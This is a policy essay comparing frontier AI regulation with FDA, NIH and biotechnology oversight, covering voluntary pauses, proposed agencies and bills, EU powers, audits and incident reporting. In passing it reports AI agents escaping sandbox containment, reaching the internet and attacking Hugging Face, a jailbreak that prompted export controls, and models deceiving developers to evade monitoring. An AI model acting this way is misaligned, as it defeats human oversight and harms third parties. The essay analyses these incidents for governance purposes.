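| What happens after a breach? | Possible loss of grants, and fines or prison for some offences involving listed pathogens | An internal investigation, with prompt notice to the board if there is a material safety risk |

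Biologists also oversee much of their own research. Most members of a biosafety committee usually work for the institution whose research they review. In 2004 the Sunshine Project, a group that campaigned against biological weapons, asked hundreds of committees for their minutes and reported that many were barely functioning. But a committee has at least two members from outside the institution, and the institution can lose its grants if it breaks the rules.

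Anthropic's chief executive has a more direct conflict of interest, being responsible for both the company's revenue and its risk decisions. Williams and Freund note that the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because the declaration would have triggered expensive safeguards or a pause. The new policy reduces that incentive mainly by making the consequences milder. Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to represent the public interest, must approve a risk report if the case for going ahead depends heavily on risks that competitors are already creating.

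The evidence is also much better in biology. Doctors have studied tuberculosis for well over a century, and the bacterium a laboratory receives today behaves much like last year's. AI agents, unlike bacteria, can search for ways out of containment. After OpenAI repaired its shared service in early July, its agents found another route to the internet within days. A containment level for AI may therefore need regular testing by skilled attackers, whereas a biological laboratory can rely more on checking that its filters and doors still work.

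Anthropic (2026) reports several breaches of its own policy in the policy's first year, including tests that it finished three days late and tests that left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. It judged that these lapses posed minimal risk. It then extended the interval between tests from three months to six, on the grounds that short deadlines led to rushed work. A laboratory that broke an NIH rule and wanted it changed would have to ask NIH.

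California law adds some outside enforcement. SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. Anthropic uses a separate document to comply with the statute, so breaching its Responsible Scaling Policy would not necessarily break the law.

### Whether AI companies could pause themselves

By most accounts, biologists kept to the 1974 pause although no law required it. Pausing was easier for them than it would be for AI companies. Many of the leading researchers knew one another and worked at universities on government grants, so a funder could later enforce what they had agreed. Few had anything to sell, since Genentech, the first major company built on the technique, was founded only in 1976. The letter calling for the pause also described the experiments precisely enough for biologists to know whether they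 were doing one.

Competition soon strained the rules. In 1977 researchers at the University of California, San Francisco, who were racing other groups to copy the gene for insulin, used a piece of carrier DNA that NIH had not yet certified. They destroyed the results and repeated the work with approved carrier DNA. Writing in *Nature* in 2008, Berg thought scientists would find it harder to agree on such rules now that many of them worked for companies.

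Frontier AI has only a handful of leading developers, so their chief executives could easily meet in one room, but the developers have far more to lose by waiting than biologists did in 1974. A biologist who postponed an experiment then risked losing some months and perhaps the credit for a discovery. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that roughly 40% of the stock market is tied to expectations about AI, and that American developers fear losing their lead to China.

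Competition law could also be an obstacle. Biologists could agree, with little legal risk, not to do an experiment, but rival companies that agree to delay their products may be breaking antitrust law. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, argues that this risk may deter developers from working together on safety even when the benefits are clear, and examines how US policy could allow such collaboration. Governments could remove this obstacle more easily than the financial ones.

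On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed its role in the attack, employees of the leading developers published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". They warn that companies may be close to automating AI research and that progress could then outrun people's ability to understand or control the results. They say every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone, and they ask the US government to support international work on the technology and institutions that countries would need if they decided to control the speed of frontier development. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, a post by the blogger thezvi, puts the number of signatories at 1,224. It also reproduces a slightly earlier count by company, with 546 at Anthropic (about 10% of staff), 350 at OpenAI (about 3%) and 199 at Google (about 2%).

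Berg and his colleagues announced in 1974 that they would stop certain experiments, and asked others to join them. "Pacing the Frontier" asked for a way to slow down later, but its signatories did not promise to stop anything. They included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who could halt his own company's training but not Google's. Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the letter, which suggests that it required little of them. Its request may still be useful if nobody has a way to slow down now.

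OpenAI slowed down voluntarily in 2026. According to Axios, Sam Altman said that the Hugging Face breach had forced the company to pause its model training. OpenAI said it delayed its frontier reinforcement-learning runs, in which a model learns by trial and error, and quarantined the research model that had driven the attack. In the autumn it also held back a new model after poor test results. A developer can therefore pause without being ruined. But OpenAI's summer pause followed an attack on another company, whereas the biologists stopped before any known accident. OpenAI also decided for itself when to restart, and its pause did not bind its competitors.

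Some legislators want the companies to act together without waiting for the federal government. In a letter of 4 September that the New York State Assembly (2026) published, the main sponsors of three state AI safety laws called on the frontier developers to coordinate, which they said was probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe. The employees had asked the federal government for help because they thought no company could realistically slow down alone.

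## A dedicated agency for AI

If developers agreed to slow down, someone would still have to check that they all did. A federal agency could do that and also enforce rules that no developer had agreed to. In 2026 members of Congress and one leading developer proposed giving the government very different amounts of power, while the White House tried to vet models without creating an agency.

### What an agency adds to a rule

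Congress could forbid the release of dangerous models and leave prosecutors and judges to apply the law. American law on medicines worked roughly this way after 1906.

An agency employs people who know the subject before a case arises. Frances Kelsey, who reviewed thalidomide for the FDA, had worked as a graduate student on the research that identified the poison in Elixir Sulfanilamide. During the Second World War she learned from work on malaria drugs that some medicines pass from a mother to her foetus. When a British doctor reported that thalidomide could damage nerves, she asked the American licensee for evidence that it was safe in pregnancy, which a judge would probably not have known to do.

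An agency can also demand information that companies would rather not share. According to the AI Now Institute, drug companies must give the FDA large amounts of internal documentation, and the agency's own analysis of their data sometimes contradicts the companies' conclusions. After the Hugging Face attack, by contrast, OpenAI set the scope of the outside investigation, which an agency with ordinary investigative powers could have set itself.

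An agency's officials can adapt their requirements to each case without waiting for a new law. The FDA and the drug company agree on what a trial will measure, so Congress doesn't have to choose measurements for every disease. An AI agency could replace a test once every new model passes it, whereas tests listed in a statute might go unchanged for years.

Finally, an agency keeps records from one case to the next. The FDA can ban people from the industry for falsifying trial records, and it can have border officials detain products from a company with a history of violations. An AI agency could look harder at the next model from a developer that had ignored an alarm.

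All this costs money. The FDA had a budget of $7.2 billion in 2024. The United States has regulated AI mainly through the consumer protection and competition laws of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which had a budget of $430 million in 2023 for all its work.

### Tutt's proposal and the AI Now study

Andrew Tutt circulated "An FDA for Algorithms" in 2016 and published it in the *Administrative Law Review* in 2017. He argued that criminal law and lawsuits would cope badly with complex algorithms, and that the United States needed uniform federal rules, expert judgement, political independence and review before sale. The agency he proposed would classify algorithms by their design, complexity and potential for harm. It could keep an algorithm off the market until trials showed it was safe and effective, and it could require disclosures and restrict how people used it.

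One of the scales Tutt suggested runs from programs that follow fixed instructions to algorithms that can improve themselves. Most of his examples were narrower than today's frontier models, but several members of Congress now want special rules for AI that helps build better AI. Tutt also hoped legislators could learn from the FDA's past crises without living through similar ones.

In 2023, Sam Altman told the Senate that he wanted an agency that would license any AI project above a certain scale of capabilities and could revoke the licence. Models would have to pass specific tests before release, and independent experts would audit the results.

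The AI Now Institute brought together former officials, doctors, lawyers, computer scientists and journalists to discuss whether AI needed an FDA, and many of them concluded "No, at least not in that exact form". The institute's 2024 study neither supports nor opposes a new agency. It finds the FDA most useful as an example of how regulation produces knowledge. The institute also wants regulators to ask whether an AI product works, because unmeasured benefits cannot justify the product's risks.

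The study describes several possible problems with a dedicated agency. One is that the "AI industry" has no settled definition, and a definition that included every company building AI for internal use would cover Walmart. A new agency would also overlap with agencies that already regulate AI in medicine, finance and consumer products. It might certify companies that had met only its formal requirements, and large developers might treat its fines as a routine expense.

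The courts are another obstacle. For decades, judges accepted an agency's reasonable interpretation of an unclear law. The Supreme Court ended that practice in *Loper Bright* in June 2024. Two years earlier, it had held that an agency needs clear authority from Congress before deciding matters of vast economic and political significance. If a law let an agency block "unsafe" models, a developer might argue that Congress never meant the word to cover models that help people commit fraud, and a judge would now decide the question without deferring to the agency. The institute therefore recommends that Congress expressly give the agency power to settle such questions, though a court could still rule that Congress had delegated too much power. The agency's technical findings would be harder to overturn, because judges still generally defer to agencies on matters of fact.

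### Genetic engineering without a new agency

The United States created no new agency for genetic engineering, a fact seldom mentioned by people who cite biotechnology as a reason to create an AI agency. In June 1986 the White House published the Coordinated Framework for Regulation of Biotechnology, which relied on existing laws. The FDA was responsible for food, drugs and medical devices, the Department of Agriculture for plants that might become pests, and the Environmental Protection Agency for pesticides and certain new microbes. Officials were to judge a product by its characteristics and intended use, whether or not a company had used genetic engineering to make it.

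One crop can involve all three agencies. Some maize contains a bacterial gene that makes the plant poisonous to insects. The EPA examines the poison, the Department of Agriculture examines whether the plant could harm other crops, and the FDA examines whether the maize is safe to eat.

This arrangement needed no new department and used specialists the government already employed. But officials sometimes had to stretch old laws a long way. No statute covered genetically engineered fish, so the FDA regulated the DNA a company had inserted into a fast-growing salmon as an animal drug. It approved the salmon in 2015, about twenty years after the company first sought approval.

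The Department of Agriculture's authority also had gaps. It could regulate an engineered crop only if the crop had a link to plant pests. Most early engineered crops did, because they contained DNA from a pest such as a bacterium that infects plants. Scotts Miracle-Gro used no such DNA when it engineered a grass to survive weedkiller, and in 2011 the department said it had no power to regulate the grass. Whether officials reviewed a plant could therefore depend on how a company had made it, despite the principle announced in 1986.

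The European Union decides whether to regulate an organism by how its genes were altered. Since 1990, anyone who wants to release a genetically modified organism there has needed permission. In 2018, the EU's highest court ruled that this requirement covered newer gene-editing techniques, even though some edited plants are indistinguishable from plants that could arise naturally. EU negotiators agreed in December 2025 to exempt many of those plants from most of the rules. European farmers grow hardly any engineered crops, while American farmers grow them on most of their maize and soybean fields. The EU law explains only part of that difference, because public hostility and national bans also contributed.

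If the United States followed its 1986 biotechnology framework for AI, it would leave diagnostic software to the FDA, driverless cars to the road safety agency and lending software to bank regulators. This approach fits the AI Now Institute's finding that FDA methods work best on products with a stated use. But none of these agencies would be responsible for a general-purpose model until someone turned it into a product. The agents that attacked Hugging Face, for example, were running on a model that OpenAI never meant to sell.

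Laws that apply above a certain amount of training computation are closer to the EU's approach to genetically modified crops, because they depend on how a developer made the model. Most rules in the EU's AI Act depend on what a system is for, but its rules for the largest general-purpose models start from the amount of computation used to train them.

### The Claude Fable 5 episode

President Trump's executive order of June 2026 set up a voluntary review of frontier models and ruled out mandatory licensing. It tested whether the government could vet these models informally. According to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*, the administration wanted to address national security risks without what the order calls overly burdensome regulation.

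The government then forced models off the market anyway. *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI* (Londoño, 2026) describes the episode for the Cato Institute, which opposes requiring approval for AI. When Anthropic widened access to its Fable and Mythos models, the White House used export controls to bar foreign nationals from using them, including those living in the United States. Anthropic found the order so hard to enforce that it shut the models down for everyone. The government lifted the controls some weeks later, after private negotiations. Claude Fable 5 returned with new safeguards that limited what it could do and sent more requests to weaker models. OpenAI also delayed GPT-5.6, reportedly at the White House's request.

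The government acted after another company reported a jailbreak, a way of getting a model to ignore its safeguards. It used export controls, which can apply within the United States because American law has long treated giving controlled technology to a foreign national as an export, even if that person lives in the country. The voluntary process gave officials no power to stop a release, so those who believed the danger was urgent had to use another law. They may also have had good reason to keep the details of the jailbreak secret, since publishing them could have taught others to use it.

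Londoño's main complaint is that nobody outside the talks knew what made the models too dangerous to sell or what later made them safe enough. Anthropic said government officials had helped test the model and had assured the company that it was safe. According to Londoño, the evidence against the model was verbal and came without a report of an expert evaluation. He calls the result a licensing system in disguise and thinks it is worse than a formal one, because companies have no published standard to meet and no procedure for appeal. He still considers FDA-style approval a poor way to govern AI, but he wants Congress to pass a law that limits what officials can do.

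Secrecy could justify withholding the jailbreak method, but it is a weaker excuse for leaving developers to guess which powers the government might use. When the FDA needs to act quickly, it can put a clinical hold on a trial by telephone. It must then give the company a written explanation within 30 days, and the company knows that it can get the hold lifted by answering that explanation. A similar rule would have let the government stop Fable just as fast. It would also have shown whether the new safeguards fixed the problem that worried officials, which is hard to judge from what either side has made public.

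### Proposals in Congress

The most ambitious bill is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026. It would create a cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence, advised by a board of experts. Work on advanced systems would stop until the department was fully staffed and had written safety rules. Stan (2026) reports in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* that any company building or selling advanced AI would then need a charter from the department. The company would also have to submit its plans before development and obtain final approval before public deployment, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

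The department would keep its powers after an AI system is released. Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* says the department could order a company to disconnect a dangerous system from the internet, modify it or make it inoperable. People who recklessly broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies could lose their authorisation to operate.

The bill would ban superintelligence permanently, whatever evidence a developer produced. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary, defines superintelligence to include systems that "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, so a system would not have to be smarter than people to be illegal. TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'* points out that regulators would have to decide when improvements across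 many abilities had gone too far. The FDA has no comparable task, since it can reject a drug but does not have to ban a whole class of medicines for being too effective.

Meanwhile, a group of senators was negotiating a milder bill. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, relays a Reuters report based on accounts from two Senate aides and two other people close to the talks. The draft would require developers to design their products to prevent catastrophes and let the government block the release of certain models it judged unsafe. Companies could challenge these decisions in federal court. The negotiators had not settled how much power the government would have or who would run the safety tests, and they had published no text by mid-September.

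Representative Jay Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act in June. The bill would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a model's development, internal use or release after finding that the model "presents an imminent catastrophic risk", according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). Unlike a power limited to release, this would cover a model like the one behind the Hugging Face attack.

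Anthropic has drafted a bill and shared it with members of Congress. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) explains that only the Commerce Department could act against a model, and only by asking a federal judge in Washington to halt it. The government would need to show a foreseeable, near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control. Because no other federal agency could suspend a model, the White House presumably could not repeat what it did to Fable.

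| Proposal | Who decides | At what stage | What happens if the evidence is inconclusive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sanders-Casar bill | A new Department of Artificial Intelligence | Before development and again before release | The department can withhold permission |
| Senate negotiators' draft | The federal government, with a challenge in court | Before release | Unsettled |
| FRONTIER Act, June version | The Secretary of Commerce | During development, internal use or release | The developer can go ahead |
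| Anthropic's draft | A federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request | Before release or during use | The developer can go ahead |

Anthropic's draft puts the burden of proof on the government, as the 1906 drug act did, but improves on that act by letting officials go to court before anyone has been hurt. A judge would still have to decide how likely the harm must be. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of causing $50 billion of damage. The possible damage is far above the draft's $1 billion limit, but the expected damage is only $500 million, and a developer's lawyers would probably argue for using the lower figure. The draft's limits are also high by the standards of medicine, where Congress began licensing vaccine makers after a contaminated antitoxin killed 13 children.

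Anthropic would obviously benefit from a law that makes its models hard to stop. But a government also recently stopped them without publishing its reasons, which gives Anthropic another understandable reason to prefer a judge.

The November 2026 elections changed the prospects of all these proposals. Democrats won at least 259 House seats and 56 Senate seats, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. Bills that haven't passed will lapse when the new Congress convenes in January. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) described the Sanders-Casar bill as facing long odds under Republican control. The bill was still in committee, and Sanders intends to reintroduce it. Senators John Thune and Ted Cruz, two of the three negotiators of the Senate draft, will lose their posts as majority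 leader and committee chair. Anthropic's text was an early private draft in November and will need a sponsor.

Democrats are also reworking the FRONTIER Act. Lau and colleagues report that Representative Lori Trahan's version would leave stricter state laws in force and require audits of AI that helps build new AI. Obernolte had not agreed to her changes. Senator-elect Abdul El-Sayed wants an independent AI safety agency, which would give the president somewhat less control over its head.

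Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so even a united Democratic party would need four Republicans. President Trump opposes broad federal control of AI, and overriding a veto would take a two-thirds vote in each chamber. A new department therefore looks unlikely before 2029, though narrower emergency powers have supporters in both parties.

### The European Commission's powers

The European Union already has a body that can order a frontier model off the market. The European Commission gained the power to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models on 2 August 2026, and it does so through its AI Office. The Commission can demand documents and test a model itself, through the developer's servers or by examining the source code, or appoint independent experts to do the testing. A scientific panel can warn the Commission about a model that may pose a systemic risk.

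If testing gives rise to "serious and substantiated concern" about such a risk, the Commission can require the developer to reduce it. It can also restrict sales of a model, withdraw it or recall it. The largest fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide yearly turnover, whichever is higher. Developers of models on sale before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

A developer in Europe bears part of the burden of proof, because it must keep evidence of how it assessed the risks. But it can release a model without permission, and the Commission has to find a reason to intervene. This arrangement is weaker than the FDA's control over new drugs, but stronger than Anthropic's draft in one important way, because the Commission can act without first persuading a judge. The developer can challenge the decision in the EU's courts afterwards.

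### Capture

An agency may come to serve the industry it regulates, a problem scholars call capture. Companies can afford more lobbyists than consumer groups can, and they know more about their products than anyone else. Officials may also hope to work for these companies later. The AI Now Institute gives the example of Scott Gottlieb, who joined Pfizer's board within four months of announcing his resignation as FDA commissioner. As commissioner, he had promoted biosimilars (close copies of biological medicines), and Pfizer is a leading maker of them.

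Lower-ranking staff also move to industry. Jeffrey Bien and Vinay Prasad reported in the *BMJ* in 2016 that, of the 26 doctors in their study who had reviewed cancer and blood drugs for the FDA in the 2000s and then left, 15 went on to work or consult for the industry. This does not show that they had favoured any company, since companies also value the knowledge of strict reviewers.

The Alzheimer's drug Aduhelm is a more direct example of a regulator's closeness to industry. FDA staff worked with its maker, Biogen, on a joint document for the agency's outside advisers, who then voted overwhelmingly that the evidence for the drug was inadequate. The FDA approved it anyway in 2021, and congressional investigators later described the process as full of irregularities. An expert board like the one Sanders and Casar propose might help, but officials can ignore its advice.

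A frontier AI agency would face a conflict of interest that drug regulators don't. Testing a large model takes a great deal of computing power, and the AI Now Institute notes that the main American suppliers are Amazon, Microsoft and Google, which also sell AI products. The agency could avoid depending on them by using government supercomputers. It could also disclose its meetings with developers and make senior staff wait before going to work for one. More broadly, the institute advises designing the agency on the assumption that industry will try to influence it.

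### Political pressure

Critics of an AI agency worry that a president could use it against companies he dislikes. Londoño considers the danger especially great for AI because models produce speech. An official could delay a model because of its political answers and give safety as the reason.

The FDA's handling of the emergency contraceptive Plan B shows how this can happen. In 2003 its advisers voted 23 to 4 in favour of sales without a prescription, but the agency refused to allow them. In 2011 the FDA's commissioner was ready to remove the age limit on non-prescription sales, but the Secretary of Health overruled her. A federal judge found in 2013 that the Secretary's decision was politically motivated and scientifically unjustified, and the FDA removed the age limit that summer. The courts corrected the decision, but by then an AI model would have been replaced several times.

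A cabinet department offers little protection from presidential control, since the president chooses its secretary and can dismiss them at any time. Under the Sanders-Casar bill, a president who wanted to prolong the pause could leave the department short of staff, and one who wanted to end it could appoint people who would write weak rules. A commission whose members serve fixed terms would be harder to control, although President Trump dismissed the two Democratic members of the FTC in 2025 despite a law that allowed this only for cause. Requiring written reasons for decisions and giving quick access to a judge may be more dependable safeguards. Anthropic's draft has a judge make the decision from the start, but it lets a model go ahead whenever the government can't prove its case.

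### Industry fees

Drug companies have paid the FDA to review their applications since 1992. Congress introduced the fees because reviews were slow. The agency used the money to hire reviewers and promised to meet deadlines. The AI Now Institute cites an estimate that fees pay for 65% of the FDA's work. That figure seems to be for its drug programme, since fees supply a little under half of the agency's total budget.

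The institute objects mainly to the terms. Every five years the FDA negotiates with the industry over how it will use the money, and reports back on whether it has met its deadlines. In 2008 Daniel Carpenter and two colleagues found that drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline were more likely to have serious safety problems later. FDA officials disputed the analysis. If the finding is right, bills that would give officials 30 days to examine a model could create a similar risk.

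Fees could be a greater problem for an AI agency because so few companies would pay them. If five developers each submitted two models a year, an agency with the FTC's 2023 budget would have to charge $43 million per model to cover its costs. The FDA charged about $4.3 million for a full drug application in 2025. Leading developers could afford the higher fee, but the agency would lose a fifth of its income if one of them left the country or stopped submitting models. Congress could avoid this by taxing developers under a fixed formula, paying the money into the Treasury and setting the agency's budget separately.

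### Scarce experts

Leading AI developers pay some researchers millions of dollars a year, which no government agency could match. The FDA has a milder version of this problem. In 2016 Congress let it pay some scientists more than the usual federal limits, up to the president's salary of $400,000. Job cuts can also make an agency harder to staff, and in 2025 the government set out to cut about 3,500 FDA jobs. According to the AI Now Institute, strict limits on moving to industry, which are meant to prevent regulatory capture, can deter the people an agency needs.

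Several proposals would have agencies borrow expertise instead. According to Crowell & Moring, Representative-elect Scott Wiener wants to revive the US Digital Service, a team of government technologists, to advise agencies on AI. Anthropic's draft would have developers test their own models and require regular reviews by outside evaluators registered with the Commerce Department. The evaluators would have 72 hours to report an imminent risk. The department would then need fewer specialists of its own, but still enough to tell good evaluators from bad ones.

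## Audits and inspections

Anthropic's draft bill proposes that officials rely on outside evaluators. How much officials could do so would depend on what the evaluators check and whether the developer can refuse any of their requests.

An evaluation tests what an AI model can do or tends to do. One example is ExploitGym, which OpenAI's agents were taking when they broke into Hugging Face. In an audit, an outside party checks whether a developer's claims are true and its practices are as stated. An auditor of OpenAI might have asked whether its sandboxes kept agents off the internet, and what on-call staff were supposed to do when an alarm went off. An inspection is a visit by an official with legal power to enter the premises and copy records. METR and Redwood Research's six days at OpenAI were not an inspection, because the company had invited them and could limit what they looked at.

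*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) uses a wider definition, in which auditors also compare a developer's practices with outside standards. Without that comparison, a developer with weak safety rules could pass an audit just by following them.

### How the FDA checks a company's evidence

The FDA runs almost none of the trials it relies on, so it needs ways to check other people's work. One is to make trials public before anyone knows the results. Since 2007, US law has required companies to register most trials beyond Phase 1 on a public website, ClinicalTrials.gov, within 21 days of enrolling the first patient. The entry states what the researchers will measure. This makes it harder for a company to hide a failed trial or to report only the measurements that looked good.

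AI developers have no such register, and selective reporting could make their evaluations nearly worthless. In the earlier example, a dangerous model had a 30% chance of passing a safety test. If the developer ran the test five times and reported only the best result, the chance of a reported pass would be 83% (1 − 0.7⁵), assuming the runs were independent. A drug company would struggle to hide four failed trials because, as Carpenter and Ezell point out, hospitals, funding agencies and outside statisticians usually know that a trial is taking place. But an AI developer can test a model on its own computers without telling anyone.

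The FDA also asks for the data on each patient, and its statisticians rerun the company's analysis. Inspectors then check whether the data are genuine, and refusing to admit them is a crime. At a trial site, they compare the submitted figures with patients' medical charts, look for signed consent forms and account for unused drugs. Laboratories that test drugs on animals have had to follow federal record-keeping rules since the late 1970s, after FDA inspectors found fabricated results at one of the country's largest testing companies.

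If a company is caught falsifying data, the FDA can stop reviewing all of the company's pending applications until the company shows that the rest of its data are reliable. The agency can also bar individual doctors from running trials, and prosecutors can seek prison sentences.

The case of the antibiotic Ketek shows what inspections can do and where they can fail. Ketek's maker, Aventis, ran a safety trial with more than 24,000 patients. In 2002 FDA inspectors visited the doctor who had enrolled the most, Anne Kirkman Campbell of Gadsden, Alabama. Aventis had paid her $400 for each of about 400 patients, and the inspectors found that she had fabricated data. She was later sentenced to 57 months in prison. The FDA also inspected nine other busy sites, found serious problems, and decided that it could not rely on the trial.

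But in January 2003, while the investigation was under way, FDA staff presented the trial to the agency's outside advisers without mentioning these problems. The advisers voted 11 to 1 for approval. The FDA approved Ketek in 2004, relying partly on safety reports from other countries, and withdrew two of its three approved uses in 2007 after patients suffered liver failure. Ann Marie Cisneros, who had monitored Campbell's site for a research firm hired by Aventis, told Congress in 2008 that she had reported warning signs months before the FDA's inspection. Unlike the FDA's inspectors, she had no power to act on them. Aventis maintained that it had not known of any fraud.

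The FDA never inspects most clinical trial sites. In 2007 the inspector general of the Department of Health and Human Services estimated that the agency had inspected about 1% of them over the previous several years. The FDA has also traditionally told foreign factories about inspections weeks ahead, while American factories usually get no notice. In May 2025 it said it would make more unannounced inspections abroad.

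Inspectors depend on tips. Dinesh Thakur, a former employee of the Indian drug maker Ranbaxy, contacted the FDA in 2005, and the agency learned largely from him that the company was inventing test results. Ranbaxy pleaded guilty in 2013 and paid $500 million. The AI Now Institute describes doctors, insurers and whistleblowers as a second line of defence where drug regulation has been too lax. It finds little equivalent in AI, where few people outside a developer have a professional duty to the public and smaller firms depend on the large ones for computing.

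### Evidence after release

Checking gets harder once a product is on sale. Companies completed only 31% of the follow-up studies they had promised for drugs approved in 2008. Newer figures are better but still not good. Steven Woloshin and colleagues reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2017 on 614 studies that the FDA had required, or companies had agreed to, in 2009 and 2010. After five or six years, companies had finished a little over half and had not started about a fifth.

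Follow-up matters most for drugs with accelerated approval, since the FDA approves them before anyone has confirmed their benefit. In 2022 the inspector general found that 104 of 278 such approvals still had unfinished confirmatory trials, and 35 of the 104 had at least one trial past its original due date. Congress responded that December by letting the FDA require a confirmatory trial to be under way before it grants approval, while the company still needs something from the agency. Auditors of an AI developer lack this leverage because no American agency has to approve its models.

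The FDA also collects reports of adverse events, meaning harms that follow the use of a drug, whether or not the drug caused them. A company that learns of a serious event not listed on the drug's label must report it within 15 days. Reporting is voluntary for doctors and patients, and most don't do it. Lorna Hazell and Saad Shakir reviewed 37 studies in 2006 and found that a median of 94% of adverse reactions went unreported.

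Underreporting makes comparisons between drugs unreliable. Suppose two drugs each generate 60 reports, but doctors report 6% of cases for the first and 2% for the second. The first drug has harmed 1,000 people and the second 3,000. The reports also don't show how many people took each drug. They are useful mainly for noticing something unexpected, which the FDA can then investigate in insurance claims and medical records.

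Carpenter and Ezell note that the National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee, a panel that advised the US government, called for a similar system for AI. Under-reporting could be worse than in medicine, where patients usually know which pills they took. The AI Now Institute points out that AI often affects people who never used it themselves and may not know that anyone else used it. Someone refused a loan or tricked by a cloned voice may not know which model was involved.

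State laws put the duty to report on the developer. Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires a frontier developer to report a "critical safety incident" within 72 hours of learning enough to reasonably believe that one has occurred. The limit is 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. California's SB 53 generally allows 15 days.

The Hugging Face attack probably would not have counted as a critical safety incident in Illinois. The definition covers some events that kill or injure people. It also covers harm from a catastrophic risk, for which the act sets a threshold of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The attack caused no such harm. The definition also includes a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, but only if this shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe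 and happens outside a test designed to bring out such behaviour. OpenAI's lawyers could have argued that this provision did not apply.

Medical device rules are wider, because they require a manufacturer to report a malfunction that hurt nobody if a repeat would be likely to cause death or serious injury. A similar rule for AI would probably have covered the attack, and perhaps the agents' unauthorised internet access seven weeks earlier. It would not have shortened the eight days in July when OpenAI didn't know its agents had broken in.

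The public would also learn less about AI than about drugs. The FDA publishes its adverse event database, whereas Illinois exempts AI incident reports from its freedom of information law and will publish an anonymised annual summary from 2029.

### Who audits AI developers

Illinois enacted SB 315, its frontier AI safety law, in July 2026. According to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), Illinois is the first state to require outside audits of frontier developers. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) confirms that the comparable laws in California and New York do not require them. The audits begin in 2028 and cover developers that have more than $500 million in yearly revenue and train models using more than 10²⁶ operations.

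The developer chooses the auditor and can pay for the work, but it can't make payment depend on the result. Neither firm may have a financial interest in the other. The auditor must have access to people with technical expertise in frontier model safety. Its main job is to determine whether the developer has substantially complied with the law's safety duties, including writing and following a safety framework. It also assesses the developer's internal controls and lists any significant failures.

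The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it. It can black out trade secrets and security details if it explains in general terms what it has removed and why. State officials can ask to see the report, but the Illinois law lets the developer redact their copy too. If the audit shows that a developer broke its own framework, the attorney general can sue for up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for a later one, but officials have no power under the law to stop a model. For the smallest company covered, $1 million is 0.2% of yearly revenue.

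In Illinois, a developer's framework must also address the risks of models it uses internally, and the developer must normally send the state a summary of its assessments of those risks every three months. Employees who manage serious risks get an anonymous internal channel for reporting dangers and monthly updates on the company's response. Other employees must rely on the state's general whistleblower law, even though an engineer who keeps the servers running might be the first to notice that an AI agent had escaped.

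California has started by regulating the auditors. In September 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom signed AB 1405, which creates a state register of AI auditors, and SB 813, which sets out how outside organisations can assess AI for compliance with state law, according to CIO Dive. The register doesn't by itself require developers to hire an auditor. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025) describes an earlier version of the bill that set minimum standards for audits carried out under other state statutes.

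The version of AB 1405 that CalMatters published in June 2026 barred auditors from seeking or accepting a job with a company while auditing it, and from auditing a company if a financial or business tie would impair their independence. It also required auditors to give the company a signed report. A version from March, summarised in AGORA's *California AB 1405 (AI auditors)*, also had a state agency handle reports of misconduct by auditors. The state could use these rules to discipline careless auditors, but it would need another law to penalise a dangerous developer.

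The largest developers have also made voluntary promises. In his essay "We Must Pace the Frontier", published on 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to embedding outside evaluators in the company. The news agency ANI reported that Sam Altman pledged to do the same at OpenAI. On 29 September, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord, which the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) describes as voluntary, calls for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company.

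| Arrangement | Who chooses and pays the checker | Access | Who sees the report | What a bad report can lead to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FDA inspection | The FDA, with public money and industry fees | A legal right to enter and to copy records | The FDA and the company; often the public, with redactions | Rejected data, bans, prosecution |
| Illinois SB 315 | The developer | All materials reasonably necessary, under the developer's security rules | The developer in full; officials and the public with redactions | A lawsuit and a fine |
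| California AB 1405 | Usually the audited company | Depends on the contract or on another law | The audited company | Depends on another law |
| White House accord | Presumably the developer | No legal right | No legal duty to publish | No legal penalty |
| Embedded evaluators | Presumably the developer | Whatever the developer agrees to | Depends on the agreement | Depends on the developer |

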